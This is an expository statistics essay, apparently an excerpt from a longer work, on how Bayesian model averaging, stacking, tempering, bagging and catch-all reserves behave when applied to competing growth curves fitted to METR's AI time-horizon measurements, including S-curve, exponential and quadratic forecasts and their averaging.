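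### Resampling two published results

Yang and Zhu simulated their data, so they knew the process that had generated it. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, instead took two well-known published analyses and asked whether slightly different data would have given the same answer.

In 2007, the economists Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters compared nine versions of a model of the American economy. One version had a posterior probability of 0.99, but they continued with their base version, which had a probability of 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues made 1,000 new data sets by joining randomly chosen blocks of the original series, which keeps most of the dependence between neighbouring quarters. In 35% of these data sets, one version again had a probability above 0.99, but five different versions reached that level across the data sets.

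The other analysis used brain scans to find where sound enters a network of three regions involved in understanding speech. The published probability for one region rounded to 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, a noticeable minority of the new data sets conclusively supported a different region.

These results show that a probability of 0.99 can be a poor guide to what a similar data set would have supported. They do not give an error rate, because resampling adds some noise and nobody knows which model is nearest to the truth in either case.

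Oelrich and colleagues then worked out what makes the log odds unstable. For two linear regressions that both assume a noise level σ when the true level is σ\*, the variance of the log odds between data sets is

(σ\*²/σ²) × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² + (σ\*⁴/2σ⁴) × ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

Here ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² is the squared difference between the two models' best possible predictions, summed over all observations. The last factor measures the flexibility that the models do not share. The odds are therefore least reliable when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, each is flexible in its own way, and both underestimate the noise.

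Suppose two curves make predictions for 20 AI systems, and the predictions differ by one standard deviation of the noise for each system. Random noise in the data then gives the log-odds between the curves a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so one standard deviation of luck multiplies or divides the odds by e^4.5, or nearly 90. If the forecaster assumes half the true noise, the log-odds become four times as large, and the same luck changes the odds by a factor of tens of millions. A forecaster can easily make this mistake by treating related AI systems from one company as independent evidence.

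Draper advised forecasters to include models from the corners of the space of possible models, so that the average reflects real structural uncertainty. Oelrich and colleagues agree that this works if the forecaster can fill the space between the corners with many more models. But posterior probabilities are least stable when there are only a few, widely separated models.

### The probability of being the best candidate

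A defender of BMA can interpret each weight as the probability that the model is the closest of the candidates to the process that generated the data, which makes sense even when all of them are false. This interpretation is right in the limit, because weight concentrates on the closest model as the amount of data grows.

With limited data, BMA weights are badly off as probabilities of being the nearest model. In the comparison of 0.42 with 0.6, the better model gets a weight above 0.99 in about 59% of data sets of 1,000 tosses, and the worse one does in 14.8%. About one in five weights above 0.99 therefore goes to the wrong model. If the weights were probabilities of being nearest, that error rate would be below 1% over many such comparisons. The BMA formula treats one candidate as the exact source of the data, so the weights don't correctly account for how much the score difference would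 vary in another sample. Pseudo-BMA+ allows for that variation, which is why it gave much less extreme weights than BMA in the example with 101 As and 99 Bs.

A forecaster who knew the correct probability that a model is the closest to the truth would still know little about how much to rely on it, because the best of four poor models may be useless. A mixture of them may also predict better than any one alone.

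### Tempering and bagging

Tempering reduces the weight of the data by raising the likelihood to a power τ between 0 and 1. For models without free parameters, this multiplies the log odds by τ. With τ = 0.2, the expected lead of 10 after 200 observations becomes 2, and the odds fall from 22,000 to 1 to about 7 to 1. A fixed power only delays the concentration, because the odds still reach 22,000 to 1 after 1,000 observations.

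Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, use a power that shrinks as the data accumulate:

τ = α / (α + n)

The whole record then never counts for more than α observations. With α = 50 and an advantage of 0.05 per observation, the expected odds stay below about 12 to 1, however long the record grows. The method also works well for the equally wrong coins, giving odds of only 1.02 to 1 after a million tosses with a gap of 1,000 between heads and tails.

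Someone has to choose α, which expresses how much mismatch between model and reality the forecaster will tolerate. A small value protects her from overconfidence but limits what she learns if one of the models is excellent. The evidence that tempering improves forecasts is also limited. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) found that, within a single model, tempering can help considerably in small samples, but the gain vanishes as the sample grows, whether or not the model is right. The paper's theory does not cover Miller and Dunson's shrinking power, because their posterior never concentrates.

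Bagging averages over data sets that might have occurred. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, draw many new data sets from the original by sampling observations with replacement, calculate the posterior model probabilities for each, and average them. Suppose 1,000 tosses of the coin give 520 heads, 40 more than the number of tails. That gap gives odds of about 11 million to 1 for the model in which heads has a probability of 0.6. In resampled data sets the gap varies around 40 with a standard deviation of about 32, so heads outnumber tails in about 90% of them, and the bagged probability of that model is about 0.90.

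The bagged probability is much more sensible, although it does not settle at one half when the two models are equally wrong. With a long record, it varies almost evenly between 0 and 1 across data sets, so one of the models still gets a probability above 0.95 about a tenth of the time. Bagging is also harder to apply to time series, because sampling single observations destroys their order. A commenter on Gelman's post suggested resampling blocks, as Oelrich and colleagues did, but a record of 20 AI systems contains only four separate blocks of five.

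### One larger model

The larger model that Gelman and his co-authors prefer to averaging avoids the choice between separate candidates. For the coin, it lets the probability of heads take any value from 0 to 1. After a million tosses of a fair coin, its estimate will almost certainly be very close to 0.5. Oelrich and colleagues' formula helps explain this result, since every value in a continuous family has neighbours with almost the same predictions. Evidence against one value therefore shifts weight to nearby values instead of a distant one.

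For growth curves, a forecaster could start from the power law, which includes the exponential as a special case, and add a ceiling that may be infinitely high. She would then report a distribution over exponents and ceilings instead of choosing one curve. The forecast would still depend on how wide the priors are, especially the prior on the ceiling if the data have not yet reached it.

The larger model can be wrong as well, and Berk's result then applies to its parameters. If time horizons follow a line that bends suddenly, the estimated exponent will become more and more precise around a value that describes no part of the record. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) shows a more serious problem. When regressions that assumed constant noise were fitted to data whose noise varied, the posterior shifted towards worse models with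 more terms as the sample grew. A mixture of many bad models can predict better than any one of them, and they gain posterior weight from their joint performance. An expanded growth model therefore needs a realistic description of the scatter as well as a flexible curve.

In Gelman's experience, stacking works much better than BMA for a list of separate models, while ordinary Bayesian inference usually works well for continuous parameters. But anyone can place separate models in a continuous family or divide a continuous family into separate models, and Gelman acknowledges that nobody has a general rule for when to switch from one approach to the other.

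Li and Dunson, in *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities*, fit a very flexible reference model and weight each candidate by exp(−nD), where n is the number of observations and D is the candidate's estimated divergence from the reference. The weights have a clear meaning even though every candidate is false, and they are less sensitive to priors. But because D is multiplied by n, a difference of 0.05 between two candidates' estimated divergences still produces odds of 22,000 to 1 after 200 observations. The forecaster also has to trust the reference, and a flexible model that follows past data closely may be little help in forecasting the next three years.

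### Reserving probability for a failure of the whole list

A catch-all is probability that the forecaster sets aside in case none of the listed models is adequate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the underlying argument in a paper about catastrophes such as those some people feared from particle colliders. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

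P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is seriously flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

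The evidence offered for the one-in-a-thousand figure comes from records of error. One analysis estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal in the field received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts can also miss something important when the stakes are high. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

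For a forecast of AI capability, A can mean that at least one listed curve is accurate enough for the purpose. This is more useful than asking whether a curve is true, because the probability need not be zero. In the earlier three-curve example, the BMA forecast of crossing a threshold was 25%. If the forecaster assigns 20% to a catch-all for the failure of the whole list, her forecast also depends on how likely she thinks crossing would be in that case. It falls to 21% if she thinks the chance would be 5%, and rises to 32% if she thinks it would be 60%. The catch-all matters far more for outcomes that are nearly impossible under the curves. If an outcome has a probability of 0.1% under the curves and 10% under the catch-all, the total is about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the catch-all.

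Ord and his co-authors regard P(X | not A) as the hardest term to estimate, and the same difficulty prevents the forecaster from updating the catch-all in the ordinary way. To apply Bayes' theorem, she needs the probability of the observed data under the hypothesis. "None of these curves is adequate" does not define that probability, because it covers a sudden halt, a leap and everything between them. Suppose the catch-all starts at 20%. If the data were a tenth as probable under it as under the listed models, its weight would fall to 2.4%. If they were ten times as probable, its weight would rise to 71%. She cannot derive either ratio from the hypothesis. Davidson's hypothesis that AGI is impossible, by contrast, had a definite likelihood.

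She could define the catch-all as a specific distribution, such as a very wide spread of growth rates. It would then have a likelihood, but it would also be one more candidate, and the longer list might still not contain a true model. Alternatively, she can keep the reserve fixed while updating the listed models' probabilities relative to one another, and revise it by judgement when those models do badly in absolute terms. For example, suppose the mixture's 90% intervals miss five of the next ten results. If the intervals were accurate and misses were independent, five or more misses would occur only about 0.16% of the time. She should clearly raise the reserve, though there is no formula for how much.

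An arbitrary reserve is still better than none. Leaving it out sets it at zero, which is also a judgement and a much less plausible one. If the forecaster specifies what the reserve predicts, a 10% reserve can lower her log score by at most 0.11 on any outcome, and it can raise the score by many times that on an outcome with almost no probability under any listed curve.

Ord and his co-authors also explain that a second argument for the same conclusion makes the reserve smaller to the extent that it is independent of the first, because independent arguments are less likely to fail together. Another curve fitted to METR's measurements would help little, since a flaw in the tasks or the human times would affect all the curves. A forecast from different evidence, such as records of how much work AI systems complete inside companies, would help more.

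### Whether scenarios avoid the problem

Scenarios without probabilities can't be overconfident in the same way, because there are no weights to concentrate. A scenario can also be useful even if every detail is wrong. For example, a rough story of very fast growth can reveal a weakness in a plan.

Omissions also affect BMA and scenario sets differently. In the three-curve example, leaving out the quadratic raises the exponential's weight from 0.71 to 0.95 and lowers the forecast from 25% to about 9.5%, because BMA redistributes the missing model's weight among those that remain. Leaving a fast-growth scenario out of a published set doesn't change the other scenarios, but a reader who plans only for the published ones is just as unprepared for fast growth.

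A set of scenarios therefore has its own catch-all problem, because the future may resemble none of them. A warning that the list is incomplete is honest, but it doesn't help the reader decide how large a reserve to keep for surprises. Planners who distrust probabilities could reply that a catch-all of 20% is hardly better founded. They can prepare for surprises in the plan itself, for instance by making decisions easy to reverse and setting dates to review them. They then don't need an exact estimate of the chance of a surprise, but flexibility costs money, and deciding how much to buy still requires some view of how likely the future is to fall outside the list.

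## Whether the data can choose between growth curves for AI capability

Weighting models by past fit can improve a forecast only if models that predict different futures also fit the past differently. METR's record of time horizons may be too short to show such differences, because several quite different curves stay close together over the period it covers and then reach the same later time horizons years apart.

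### Four curves with almost the same fit

METR works in two stages. It estimates a time horizon for each AI system, then draws a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons. The LessWrong reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, does both at once with an item-response model, which educational testers use to compare students who sat exams of uneven difficulty. AI systems take the place of the students, and METR's tasks take the place of the questions:

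P(system i succeeds on task j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the system's ability, bⱼ is the task's difficulty, and aⱼ measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need, plus a random part for each task. The random part is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

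Ability follows one of four curves over time. It also has a random part, because two systems released on the same day need not be equally capable. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. The four fits differ only in this curve, and they give these dates for a 50% success rate, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
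| Exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power-law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

For 125-year tasks, the intervals from the exponential and quadratic curves overlap by only nine months. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

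The four fits are almost equally good. Their total leave-one-out log scores differ by at most about 6 points, and all four have a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result) of 0.067. The author concludes that the data cannot separate the curves and that "your priors rule here".

A forecaster who mechanically converted these scores into weights would reach a very different conclusion. Pseudo-BMA makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the total score, so a gap of 6 points becomes odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1, and the worst-fitting curve gets almost no weight. When the author added METR's older data, the largest gap shrank to about 3 points, or odds of about 20 to 1.

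The author's reading is better, because a gap in scores means little without its standard error. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* shows that software for these comparisons prints the two side by side. With 230 tasks and 20 AI systems there are 4,600 results, so a gap of 6 points is only 0.0013 per result. If the difference between two curves' scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 from one result to the next, the standard error of the total would be 0.1 × √4,600, or 6.8, which is larger than the gap. Averaging over that uncertainty would give the better-scoring curve a weight of about 80% against its rival, or odds of 4 to 1. Results on similar tasks are also not independent, which probably makes the true standard error larger.

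The design of the test also makes a near tie likely, whatever the true growth curve is. If the forecaster leaves out one of GPT-5's results, more than 200 others remain to estimate its ability from, so the growth curve adds almost nothing to the prediction. Assuming the scores were computed by leaving out single results, as is usual with this kind of model, they mostly measure how well each fit describes the tasks, which all four do in the same way. A sharper test would leave out whole AI systems, preferably the latest ones, but it would have about 20 observations instead of 4,600.

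METR's data can settle some other questions. Korenblit compared three distributions for the scatter in human completion times, and the best one beat the others by 67 and 122 points. But when he compared a straight growth line with one that bends in early 2024, the bent line received 64% of the stacking weight, a result he called "a lean, not a clear win".

The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from its prior, so the data contained practically no information about it. The power-law fit did give some evidence against slower-than-exponential growth. The reanalysis did not test how much the forecasts depend on the priors, and its author expected little effect because there is a lot of data. That is doubtful for the curvature, because how well it can be estimated depends on the number of AI systems, however many tasks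 each one attempts.

Estimates of the curves' level at an 80% success rate also differ. The reanalysis gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length. The horizon falls to 48 seconds for a task picked at random from those of the same length, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. METR's figure is about 15 minutes.

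A statistician who works with METR replied that his model, which also allows for variation in difficulty, gives recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that some of the apparent variation in difficulty in the reanalysis comes from errors in the task lengths, since only about five of the 30 longest tasks have times from humans who completed them.

This disagreement about what AI systems can do reliably today exceeds a factor of ten, but it affects distant forecasts less than the choice of curve does. Under the exponential, moving from an average task to a random one delays the forecast date for 125-year tasks by 20 months. Replacing the exponential with the quadratic brings that date forward by 34 months for an average task and 44 months for a random one.

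### An S-curve with a ceiling of about five hours

Ge and colleagues thought that the record already showed a slowdown. They took 15 leading AI systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

h = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The inflection point, at which growth in h is fastest, came out at 6 June 2025. METR had fitted the same kind of curve to earlier data and placed the inflection far in the future.

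They then compared the mean squared errors of several curves. The two-part models in the table multiply a curve for basic ability by one for the gain from reasoning.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Simple S-curve | 27.37 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Two-part model with flexible splines | 511.80 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.67 |

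The simple S-curve appears to fit much better than the exponential in a comparison that Ge and colleagues themselves call unfair. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a factor-of-two error counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. The table measures errors in minutes, so a factor of two is a few seconds at most for GPT-2 but more than an hour for GPT-5, and the latest systems decide the result. The exponential's squared errors over the 15 systems total about 5,100 squared minutes, which a single error of 71 minutes would account for.

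The simple S-curve is also the only one they fitted by minimising this error. It has three parameters, while the exponential has two, and they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. The last row of the table shows how much the fitting method matters. The two-part model with exponentials includes METR's exponential as the limiting case in which reasoning adds nothing, yet its error is eight times as large. That could not happen if both had been fitted to minimise the same error.

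The simple S-curve's ceiling is below five and a quarter hours, because the curve had passed half its ceiling by GPT-5's release date and was then at 157 minutes at most. GPT-5's horizon is 137 minutes, and the curve misses it by no more than about 20 minutes because its squared errors add up to only about 411. If the curve passed exactly through GPT-5's horizon, its ceiling would be about four and a half hours.

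New measurements passed this ceiling almost immediately. METR published its estimate for GPT-5.2 the same week the paper appeared. According to Lee, that estimate was about half the 12 hours METR soon gave Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at the top of the range its tasks could measure. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put this at roughly 16 hours and noted METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy.

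METR's larger task suite makes the comparison less direct. Lee gives GPT-5 about three hours on the larger suite, up from 2 hours 17 minutes on the older one. Raising the S-curve's ceiling in the same proportion gives just under seven hours. Some of METR's alternative estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 are lower than that, but Claude Mythos Preview was still at more than double the adjusted ceiling. These results are strong evidence against a plateau at around five hours, but no evidence against one at, say, 200 hours.

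The two-part model puts the inflection for basic ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, and it stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026. Starting from three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives 5.4 hours in February 2026 and 7.3 hours in May. METR measured about 12 hours in February and at least 16 in May. These measurements exceeded both curves by about the same factor, so a forecaster could not use them to choose between the two.

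If basic ability had nearly levelled off by June 2026, the two-part horizon can at most double after that, which implies a ceiling of about 16 hours. METR's old suite stopped giving reliable values at about that length, so only longer tasks could test the ceiling.

### Why a distant ceiling leaves no trace

METR gives two reasons for not fitting an S-curve. It has seen no sign of slowing, and when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small changes in them produce wildly different ceilings. The second reason undermines the first. If E is the exponential that an S-curve follows at the start, the S-curve's height is

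h = E / (1 + E/γ)

When the exponential is at a tenth of the S-curve's ceiling, the S-curve is only 9% below it. When the S-curve reaches half its ceiling, it is half as high as the exponential. METR's error bars for a single system's time horizon have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. A trend through several systems is more precise, but a slowdown would still be hard to see until the horizon was within a doubling or two of its ceiling. The lack of visible slowing is therefore good evidence against a ceiling just above today's best system, but almost no evidence against one ten times higher.

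Forecasters then need some other argument about how long the growth will last. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the S-curve by Ge and colleagues at the top of a list of plateaus that forecasters announced too early, which also includes official forecasts of solar power and birth rates. The essay accepts that all exponential growth ends, and recommends studying the causes of the trend to work out when. For someone who knows nothing about the causes, it proposes Lindy's law, under which a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has.

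In one version of the law, a trend that has lasted T years will last at least s more with probability T/(T + s). The essay dates the growth in AI capability from 2019, so the trend was seven years old, and the chance that it would end within two more years was 2/9, or 22%.

The rule is a reasonable starting point, but its answer depends heavily on what counts as the trend. If the trend is the faster growth that began around 2024, it was only two years old, and the rule implied a 50% chance that it would end within the next two years. The essay's list also leaves out the people who correctly predicted a plateau, although the essay mentions that aircraft speed records stopped rising.

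*Position*, a later conference version of the S-curve paper, still argues that the inflection has passed. It adds a call for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts. The paper's own results support that call, because the curve with by far the smallest error on past data failed to predict the next few systems.

### How METR's own choices move the horizons

The time horizons are estimates, and the choices made in estimating them can change the shape of the most recent part of the curve. In its sensitivity analysis of March 2026, METR varied these choices and recalculated the results, focusing mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

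| Change | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
| --- | --- |
| A different sample of tasks | often a factor of two in either direction |
| Another curve for success against task length | up to 35% lower |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other systems |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
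| No extra weight for diverse tasks, or no very short tasks | less than 10% |

Surprisingly, a few careless errors on easy tasks can lengthen a system's measured horizon. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives a strong system almost no chance of failing a very easy task, so it has to become much shallower to fit such a failure. A shallower curve also falls more slowly across long tasks, where there are few tasks to constrain it, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

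METR tested the alternative curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting each AI system's results on the omitted family. The most accurate version gave all AI systems the same slope. It estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over eight hours instead of 12. This test can show which curve best relates success to task length, but not how horizons grow over time, because it doesn't involve predicting the results of a new AI system.

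The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, when only private tasks are counted. Almost all of this fall comes from excluding five or six public tasks in AI research engineering. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always succeeded on them, whereas its predecessor had mostly failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the system is good at problems of this kind.

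Errors in the task lengths are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that seem longest probably seem so partly because their lengths were overestimated, which raises the horizons of the best systems. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes on the full suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks. METR warns against relying on these numbers, because adding a realistic amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

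Most of these changes lower the latest horizons more than the earlier ones, so they also weaken the evidence that growth has sped up. The estimated horizon rose from three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is two doublings in six months. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was instead 7 hours 38 minutes and GPT-5's value stays the same, the doubling time over that period was about four and a half months instead of three. That is close to the 4.3 months from the exponential fit, so steady exponential growth would be enough to explain it.

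A METR author also warns that most of METR's longest tasks lack human completion times, so a consistent error in researchers' guesses at those times could make growth in 2025 look faster or slower than it was. Random errors mostly cancel out of the trend when there are enough AI systems, but an error that grows with task length can produce or hide a curve.

The 16-hour limit removes evidence that could help distinguish the curves. Suppose the exponential gives the next AI system a 60% chance of exceeding 16 hours and the quadratic gives it 90%. If METR can report only that the system passed 16 hours, the odds favouring the quadratic increase by a factor of 1.5, whether the true horizon is 17 hours or 100. An exact measurement of 100 hours might have favoured the quadratic strongly. Results from the old suite could therefore rule out low ceilings, but they could do little to distinguish exponential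 growth from faster growth.

### Doubling times depend on where the record starts

METR's doubling time of seven months comes from an exponential fitted to AI systems from 2019 onwards. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, or doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months.

The starting date of the data used to fit a curve can affect the forecast as much as the curve's shape. Going from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month of 167 hours requires 3.8 doublings. That takes about 27 months at the old rate of seven months per doubling, and about 14 months at 3.6 months per doubling. In early 2025, METR extrapolated the slower trend and expected AI to complete one-month tasks in 2030. The reanalysis also fits an exponential, but to more recent data, and its forecast is September 2028.

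Fitting a curve to a long window of data assumes that the same process has driven growth since GPT-2, while using a short window assumes that something changed. A plausible candidate for the change is training AI systems to reason step by step. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first system that a developer had explicitly trained this way, in 2024, a few months after Korenblit's bend. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast growth partly to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from whether its attempts succeed. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it was a small share of their computing costs. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once the training became a large share.

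The acceleration in 2024 can support three forecasts. If growth jumped to a new constant rate, an exponential fitted to the later data is right. If the jump was one stage of a continuing acceleration, a quadratic is closer to the truth. If reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost, growth will slow back towards one doubling every seven months. All three fit the record up to 2025 fairly well because they differ mainly in what they predict after that. Choosing between them requires evidence about causes, such as how much more developers can increase their spending on reinforcement learning.

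### Newer measurements from outside the old series

Some of that evidence appeared in November 2026, when METR reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic after examining the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a benchmark index Anthropic uses had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that share very uncertain.

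This is the most direct evidence so far for growth faster than exponential, because it includes a mechanism that could continue. But the result depends on which AI systems the analyst includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the publicly released systems alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased systems are included. Outside forecasters who fit curves to public releases may therefore lack the most informative data for choosing between those curves.

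Even the full data are consistent with several growth paths. If the rate of progress has risen to 1.9 times its old level and stays there, next year's progress will be 1.9 times the old annual amount, but if the rate rises by the same factor again, it will be 3.6 times that amount. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. It found no major obstacle that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so other forecasters cannot check the estimate properly.

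Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's evaluations of public AI systems on abilities that matter for AI research. Some abilities kept growing exponentially on METR's longer tasks, which makes a ceiling near 16 hours less likely for tasks that a program can grade. Newsroom America reports that AI systems did worse on work that requires judgement, and were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A single growth curve may therefore not describe both kinds of work.

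OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks give a rough check on growth outside METR's suite. Besides the rise in its agents' success rate from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours between March and October 2026, OpenAI reports a rise from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting each group at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points gives these estimates:

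| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon barely grew. Naam argues against METR extrapolations using the 80% horizon, which he finds grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than they imply. He may be right about tasks that models complete 80% of the time, while METR's rate still holds for tasks they complete half the time.

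The 80% values are much less certain than the others, because they extend the curve well beyond the success rates that OpenAI observed in either group. The mix of tasks could also explain part of the rise. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished AI systems. If researchers hand over more monitoring, the average success rate rises even if the agents have not improved. Because these figures cover only two dates, they cannot show whether the growth rate is changing.

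## Averaging AI forecasts that disagree

When the data don't show which growth curve is right, a forecaster can still average the curves' predictions. The result depends on whether the forecaster averages time horizons, dates or probabilities, and some of these averages hide the disagreement between the curves far more than others.

### Levels, rates and dates

Suppose one model predicts that the time horizon of AI systems will double every 4 months, and another predicts that it will double every 12 months. Over three years, the first predicts nine doublings, or growth by a factor of 512, and the second predicts three doublings, or growth by a factor of 8. The arithmetic mean of the two factors is 260, and the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 64.

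The faster model accounts for 98% of the arithmetic mean. Over longer periods its share approaches 100%, and the average becomes the faster curve delayed by one doubling, or four months, so the slower model's forecast has almost no effect. Cutting the faster model's weight from 50% to 10% lowers the mean to 58, but the faster model still accounts for 88% of it.

Equal weights can also apply to the models' growth rates or doubling times:

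| Quantity averaged | Growth over three years | Time to grow a hundredfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizons | 260 times | 30 months |
| Doublings per year | 64 times | 40 months |
| Doubling times | 23 times | 53 months |

Averaging the two models' doublings per year is the same as taking the geometric mean of their horizons. One model reaches a hundredfold rise in 27 months and the other in 80, and averaging their doubling times is the same as averaging those two dates.

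The arithmetic mean of the horizons is right for a planner whose gains or losses grow in proportion to the horizon, because the expected gain or loss is then proportional to that mean. If each doubling matters about equally, the geometric mean makes more sense. Averaging probabilities avoids the choice between means. For example, a hundredfold rise within three years happens under the first model but not the second, so equal weights give it a probability of 50%, whether the forecaster measures horizons in hours or in logarithms of hours.

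### When one curve never crosses

A mean date can be calculated only if every model gives a date. A saturating curve whose ceiling is below the threshold never reaches it, so giving that curve any weight, even 1%, makes the mean date infinite. The forecaster could assign the curve a late date such as 2100, but the choice is arbitrary. If the curve has a weight of 25%, changing 2100 to 2200 makes the mean 25 years later.

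She could also leave the curve out and report the mean date assuming that AI systems do cross the threshold. That number is sensible if she labels it, though readers can easily mistake it for a forecast that the systems will cross it. The median date exists as long as the total probability of ever crossing is above one half. The probability of crossing by a given date always exists, and a curve that never crosses contributes zero to it.

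### The four-curve average

The four growth curves in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* come with dates for succeeding half the time on one-month tasks, and a normal distribution can stand in for each set of simulated dates. For the exponential, the 95% interval runs from March 2028 to May 2029. That is 14 months, and since a normal distribution's 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, the standard deviation is 3.6 months. The end of 2027 comes 8.5 months before the middle of September 2028, the mean date. That is 2.4 standard deviations, so the exponential gives a probability of about 1% by then. The same calculation for the other curves, with the saturating one set to zero, gives:

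| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 1% | 84% |
| Power-law | 46% | 99% |
| Quadratic | 62% | almost 100% |
| Saturating | 0% | 0% |
| Equal weights on all four | 27% | 71% |
| Equal weights without the saturating curve | 36% | 94% |

The published intervals extend slightly further on the late side than on the early side, so these figures could be off by a few points.

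Including the saturating curve moves the median date only from March to June 2028, but it raises the chance that AI systems will not have reached the threshold by the end of 2028 from 6% to 29%. A forecaster who published only the median would leave out most of the disagreement. After 2028, the four-curve average probability of reaching the threshold hardly rises, because it cannot exceed 75%.

Readers can change the 25% weight on the saturating curve. If that curve has weight w and the other three share the rest equally, the probability by the end of 2028 is 94% × (1 − w), so a weight of 10% gives 85%. A weight of 10% may be more reasonable than 25%, because the lack of visible slowing is evidence against a nearby ceiling, but it is still a judgement.

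The averages also depend on how the forecaster groups the curves. If the quadratic and the power law are treated as two versions of superexponential growth and share one third of the weight, the averages fall to 18% by the end of 2027 and 61% by the end of 2028. In an illustration from the reanalysis, a forecaster who believes only in superexponential growth and weights those two curves equally gets a probability of 54% by the end of 2027, twice the four-curve average.

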